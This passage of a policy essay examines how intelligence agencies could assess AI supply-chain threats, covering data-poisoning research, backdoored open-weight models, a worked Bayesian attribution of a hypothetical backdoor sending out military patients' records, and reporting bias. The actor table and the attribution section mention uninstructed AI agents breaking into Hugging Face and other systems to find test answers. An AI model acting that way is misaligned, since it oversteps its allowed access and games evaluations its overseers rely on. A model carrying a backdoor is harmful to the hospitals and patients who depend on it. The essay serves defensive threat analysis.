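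The White House also told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, ODNI and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies by early October 2026 to protect the most advanced American AI from threats such as distillation. These partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint testing and help with vetting staff. The secretary of state, in consultation with the director of national intelligence, must develop a strategy for sharing findings on foreign AI threats with allies. The memorandum does not require the agencies to publish any of this intelligence.

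### Attacks that could happen and attacks that have

Other governments have said more in public, but their statements mix warnings that an attack is possible, usually because researchers have demonstrated it in a laboratory, with assertions that somebody has carried one out.

The Australian guide to AI supply chains makes the strongest public assertion, that hostile actors are already poisoning training data. Eight agencies signed it, including the NSA, New Zealand's NCSC and South Korea's National Intelligence Service. They attribute the claim to earlier joint guidance on data security and to outside research that found several organisations had been victims. They name no attacker and give neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence. The eight signatures don't show that each agency confirmed the claim independently, so an analyst following ODNI's rules would want to trace it to the first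 agency that saw the evidence.

The same guide's claims about malicious files on model-sharing sites are better supported, because researchers have found such files and can show them to others.

China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, issued a public warning about data poisoning in August 2025. It cited research in which a model's harmful output rose by 11.2% when false text made up 0.01% of the training data, and by 7.2% when it made up 0.001%. This experiment shows that an attacker could do damage with very little text, which is consistent with other poisoning studies, but it isn't evidence that such an attack has happened.

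In Europe, the concern is propaganda. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, works under the prime minister's national security secretariat but is not a spy service. In February 2024 it exposed a network of at least 193 websites that relayed pro-Russian material. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested that the network's operators might be publishing for the programs that collect AI training text, because the sites put out enormous amounts of material and attracted few human readers.

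There is good evidence that the websites exist, but the evidence of their purpose is circumstantial, and their effect on models is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. Researchers writing in a Harvard journal later that year found a rate of about 5% using different questions. Neither figure proves data poisoning, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and can repeat a false claim from a page they have just read, with no change to their weights.

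### A draft of the missing entry

An entry on AI supply chains could cover who is able and willing to tamper with the systems that American organisations use over the next 12 months. The table combines what ODNI reports about each actor's general behaviour with known attacks. The attack routes listed for the states are inferences, and no public evidence shows that any of these states has planted a backdoor in a published model.

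| Actor | Intent | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Lead the world in AI; spy; prepare for disruption in a conflict | Most active cyber threat; strong AI developers | Break-ins; paid accounts for copying models; popular open-weight models |
| Russia | Spread disinformation; carry out sabotage it can deny | Advanced cyber forces | Web pages that end up in training data |
| North Korea | Raise money; steal secrets for its weapons programmes | At least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes | IT workers hired under false identities |
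| Criminals | Passwords, computing power, ransoms | Several successful attacks on AI software packages | Public package indexes and model-sharing sites |
| Uninstructed AI agents | Whatever completes the task, such as finding a test's answers | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | Badly isolated tests with a route to the internet |

The consequences range from stolen passwords at one company to bad medical summaries in hundreds of hospitals. More likely attacks aren't necessarily more harmful, so the entry needs a separate judgement for each kind of attack. The three judgements below illustrate how an agency might word and defend them.

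*Criminals will likely compromise a widely used AI software package within 12 months.* The attacks on PyTorch, LiteLLM and the library that delivered mining software in 2024 all happened within about four years, a rate of 0.75 a year. If attacks came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year would be 1 − *e*^−0.75, or about 53%. The real chance is higher, because there must have been other, less famous attacks. An agency could hold this view with high confidence, because the attacks leave evidence that anyone can inspect.

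*A foreign state will very likely try to steal unreleased weights or research from an American developer.* In the 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration judged that foreign states "almost certainly aim" to obtain the results of American AI research. States may not act on that aim, which is a reason to use "very likely", one band lower. Confidence would be moderate because companies have kept break-ins quiet before, as OpenAI did in 2023, so the public record is a poor guide to how often anyone tries.

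*It is very unlikely that a foreign state has already planted a backdoor in a widely used open-weight model.* Here the agency should have low confidence, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose analysts start with a 20% chance that such a backdoor exists, and think defenders would have found and announced it one time in five. Nobody has announced one. That silence has an 80% chance if the backdoor exists and a 100% chance if it doesn't, so the estimate falls only to

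(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 1.00) ≈ 17%.

The answer depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. An agency with a secret source inside a hacking unit could do much better, and intelligence would add more to what companies already know on this judgement than on any other.

The entry should end with signs that would change these judgements:

| Would raise the estimate of state tampering | Would lower it |
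|---|---|
| A laboratory reproduces a trigger, and the stolen data goes to a server that a state's hackers have used | The same behaviour turns up in models that other developers trained separately on similar public data |
| Somebody quietly buys up expired web domains that appear in popular training datasets | Tests of several hundred popular models, chosen at random, find no backdoors |
| Applicants with false identities seek jobs that give access to stored weights | A hacking group's captured files show interest only in passwords |
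| Unconnected suppliers report the same uploading account | The suspect account belongs to a student or a security researcher |

### Four explanations for one backdoor

Analysts use the same method for attribution, which means establishing who was responsible for a single event. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has been sending patient records to an unknown address. Analysts consider four explanations: an accident in training or configuration, a criminal, a state, and an AI agent that nobody told to do it. Before looking at the details, they estimate from past cases a 10% chance that a state was responsible.

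Investigators then discover that the assistant ignores most patients and sends out only the records of military staff. Analysts estimate how probable this finding would be under each explanation. They multiply each estimate by the probability they first gave that explanation, then divide each product by the sum of the products.

| Explanation | Chance before | Chance of this finding | Product | Chance after |
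|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Crime | 45% | 16% | 7.2% | 48% |
| State | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 40% |
| Uninstructed agent | 15% | 8% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.0% | 100% |

The probability of this finding is 60% if a state was responsible, six times the 10% average for the other three explanations, weighted by their starting probabilities. The finding raises the probability that a state was responsible from 10% to 40%, which is still "unlikely" in ODNI's terms.

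That word is correct, but on its own it would mislead nearly every reader. A minister might conclude that the agencies had ruled out foreign governments, when a state is almost as likely as criminals to be responsible and no explanation has a probability of 50% or more. The analysts should give the probabilities for both, or at least say that they can't choose between them.

The starting figure matters as much as the evidence:

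| Chance of a state before the finding | Chance after | US term |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | Very unlikely |
| 5% | 24% | Unlikely |
| 10% | 40% | Unlikely |
| 20% | 60% | Likely |
| 30% | 72% | Likely |

Two agencies could agree on every fact in a case and still publish opposite conclusions if they started with different estimates of how likely an attack was. Readers can see this difference only if each agency states its starting estimate. Past cases give little help in choosing one, since investigators have confirmed so few attacks on models.

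A second finding could raise the estimate from 40% to 55%, the bottom of "likely", even if it were only about 1.8 times more likely if a state was behind the attack than if not. But it has to be independent of the first. A finding that the assistant also skips retired soldiers would mostly repeat what analysts already knew, and counting it in full would exaggerate the case.

Attackers can also plant clues. A criminal could pick out military records to look like a foreign spy. If that possibility makes the finding only twice as likely when a state is responsible as when one isn't, the chance that a state is responsible is 18%, or "very unlikely". Analysts should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a conversation about the operation intercepted before anyone had discovered the attack.

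Analysts who leave an explanation off their list give it a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. An investigator at Hugging Face in July 2026 who had considered only criminals and states would have kept choosing between them, however good the evidence became. Without developers' help, intelligence agencies can't rule out that an AI agent acted without instructions, because the evidence may exist only in the logs of the company that runs the agent. The categories can also overlap, because a state may hire criminals or direct an agent. Analysts should decide in advance to count both cases as "state".

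### Reports from an unrepresentative few

Assessments based on company reports can be skewed when some sectors report more of their incidents than others. Suppose attackers tamper with models at 50 banks and 100 hospitals. The banks, under strict rules, report 80% of the incidents, and the hospitals report 10%. The agency receives 40 reports from banks and ten from hospitals, and wrongly concludes that attackers hit banks four times as often as hospitals, when they actually hit twice as many hospitals.

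Analysts can correct for uneven reporting if they know roughly how much each industry reports. Testing a random sample of the models in use would be better because it doesn't depend on victims coming forward, though it would still miss backdoors that current tests can't find. An agency's own spying can also help, since a hacking group's target list shows whom it attacks whether or not the victims report the attacks. But this evidence is biased towards groups the agency already watches.

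### Secret findings

An agency that learns about a poisoned model may be unable to tell the people who run it. The finding may come from an informant or from a computer the agency has hacked, and a warning would prompt the attackers to look for the leak. The finding may also be classified, and hospital staff rarely have security clearances, while a volunteer in another country who maintains an AI library will never get one.

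Agencies can share a warning with less risk to their source by writing a second version of the report that omits the source and gives little more than the poisoned file's checksum. This works well when many people could have found the file. If only three people knew that it was poisoned, even the checksum might expose the informant, and the agency has to weigh the risk to one source against the harm to several hundred hospitals. It will be inclined to protect the source, because it bears the loss of an informant itself while strangers bear the harm from the model. Requiring someone outside the agency to review each decision to stay silent would help correct this bias.

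### Inflated warnings and wary companies

Agencies can gain money and influence from a frightening assessment, and so can the security companies whose research they quote. It is easy to present a laboratory result as a current danger. Assessments also sometimes understate a threat that a government would prefer not to discuss.

ODNI requires analysis to be independent of political considerations and has an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints. Outsiders can't see whether these safeguards work, but they could check an agency's forecasts against events if the forecasts were published. If an agency calls 20 events "unlikely", between four and nine of them should happen. If the agency exaggerates threats, too few of them will. This check is harder for backdoors, because an undetected event looks the same as one that never happened.

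Companies have doubts about sharing information with intelligence agencies. These agencies attack computer systems as well as defending them, so one that learns of a flaw may be tempted to keep it secret for its own use. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or withhold them. Foreign customers may also be less willing to buy from a developer that sends its incident data to the NSA.

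Government contractors have another reason to hesitate before reporting incidents. In the same memorandum that offers partnerships, the White House tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that AI systems must be reliable and controllable. A developer could reasonably fear that several candid incident reports would look like repeated violations. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, and sharing threat intelligence is one of the permitted grounds, but they can refuse.

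Most of these fears would shrink if companies reported to a civilian agency such as CISA, which could pass on only the detection data that analysts need, under written limits on its use. Analysts would get less detail but probably more reports, and many brief reports are more useful than a few detailed ones for estimating how common an attack is.

### A proposed centre for shared secrets

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). The center would be a permanent organisation where government analysts and staff from the leading AI companies work together on classified information.

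Hersman's argument starts from a dispute in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. The government allowed them back on 30 June. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, without agreed facts. She thinks the next dispute could concern biology, where real cases of misuse are rare, most information about the threat is secret, and there is no established channel for sharing it.

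Under Hersman's plan, companies would learn what hostile groups are trying to do, which would help them design safeguards and tests. In return, agencies would get prompt reports of suspicious behaviour by the companies' users, with sensitive details removed. She argues that existing bodies can't do this because they lack legal authority, secure computers and enough people with high clearances. The June memorandum doesn't call for such a centre, but she suggests officials could create one under its instruction to form partnerships.

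Hersman designed the centre to address the misuse of models, giving priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. She leaves cybersecurity incidents mainly to the existing information-sharing centres. A backdoor that makes a model omit allergies from medical summaries would therefore be a low priority for the centre.

Still, it could help with cases like the stolen military records. An agency may know that a state's hackers have used the server. The developer may know which account downloaded the original model shortly before the altered copy appeared. Neither fact is conclusive alone, and at present each would hesitate to tell the other. Analysts at the centre could combine the two facts within hours.

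Company staff with clearances couldn't repeat a classified finding to their own engineers, let alone to a hospital. The centre's members would be the frontier developers, while many publishers and hosts of open-weight models would be outside it, including Chinese companies that could never join. For supply chains, the centre would be worthwhile only if it had to produce an unclassified warning in each case, or record who decided against one and when that decision expires. CISA and the industry centres could then distribute any warning.

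### An intelligence chief in the chair

Trump has put an intelligence official in charge of AI policy more broadly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, jointly lead its working group on the September accord with AI companies.

The choice makes sense because Clayton can direct the agencies to collect information on attacks against AI suppliers and ask them all for a joint assessment. He can also declassify intelligence after consulting the agency that produced it, which gives him more power than almost anyone else in Washington to get a warning to a hospital.

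The main objection is that he now has two jobs that ODNI's own rules try to keep separate. As chair, he recommends policy and presses companies to report attacks. The task force's leaders have told them that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated. As director, he oversees the analysts who judge how serious the threat is. Those analysts could feel pressure to overstate it, because finding that state tampering with models was very unlikely would weaken the case for his programme. They could also feel pressure to understate it, because the administration wants agencies to adopt AI quickly and might not welcome an alarming report. Companies that already worry about reporting to spies will also notice that the chair asking them to report is the director.

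The task force has not yet asked intelligence agencies for analysis. Stan reports that it will commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The first area could include supply chains, but there is no commitment to cover them. Science advisers can explain how a backdoor works, but they can do little to establish whether a foreign state planted one because they don't run informants or intercept messages.

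The National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that prepares the annual assessment, could answer that question. Clayton could protect the council's independence by letting it choose its own wording and print any agency's dissent beside the main judgement. If ODNI keeps to its usual timetable, the next assessment will appear around March 2027, a few weeks after the task force is due to finish.
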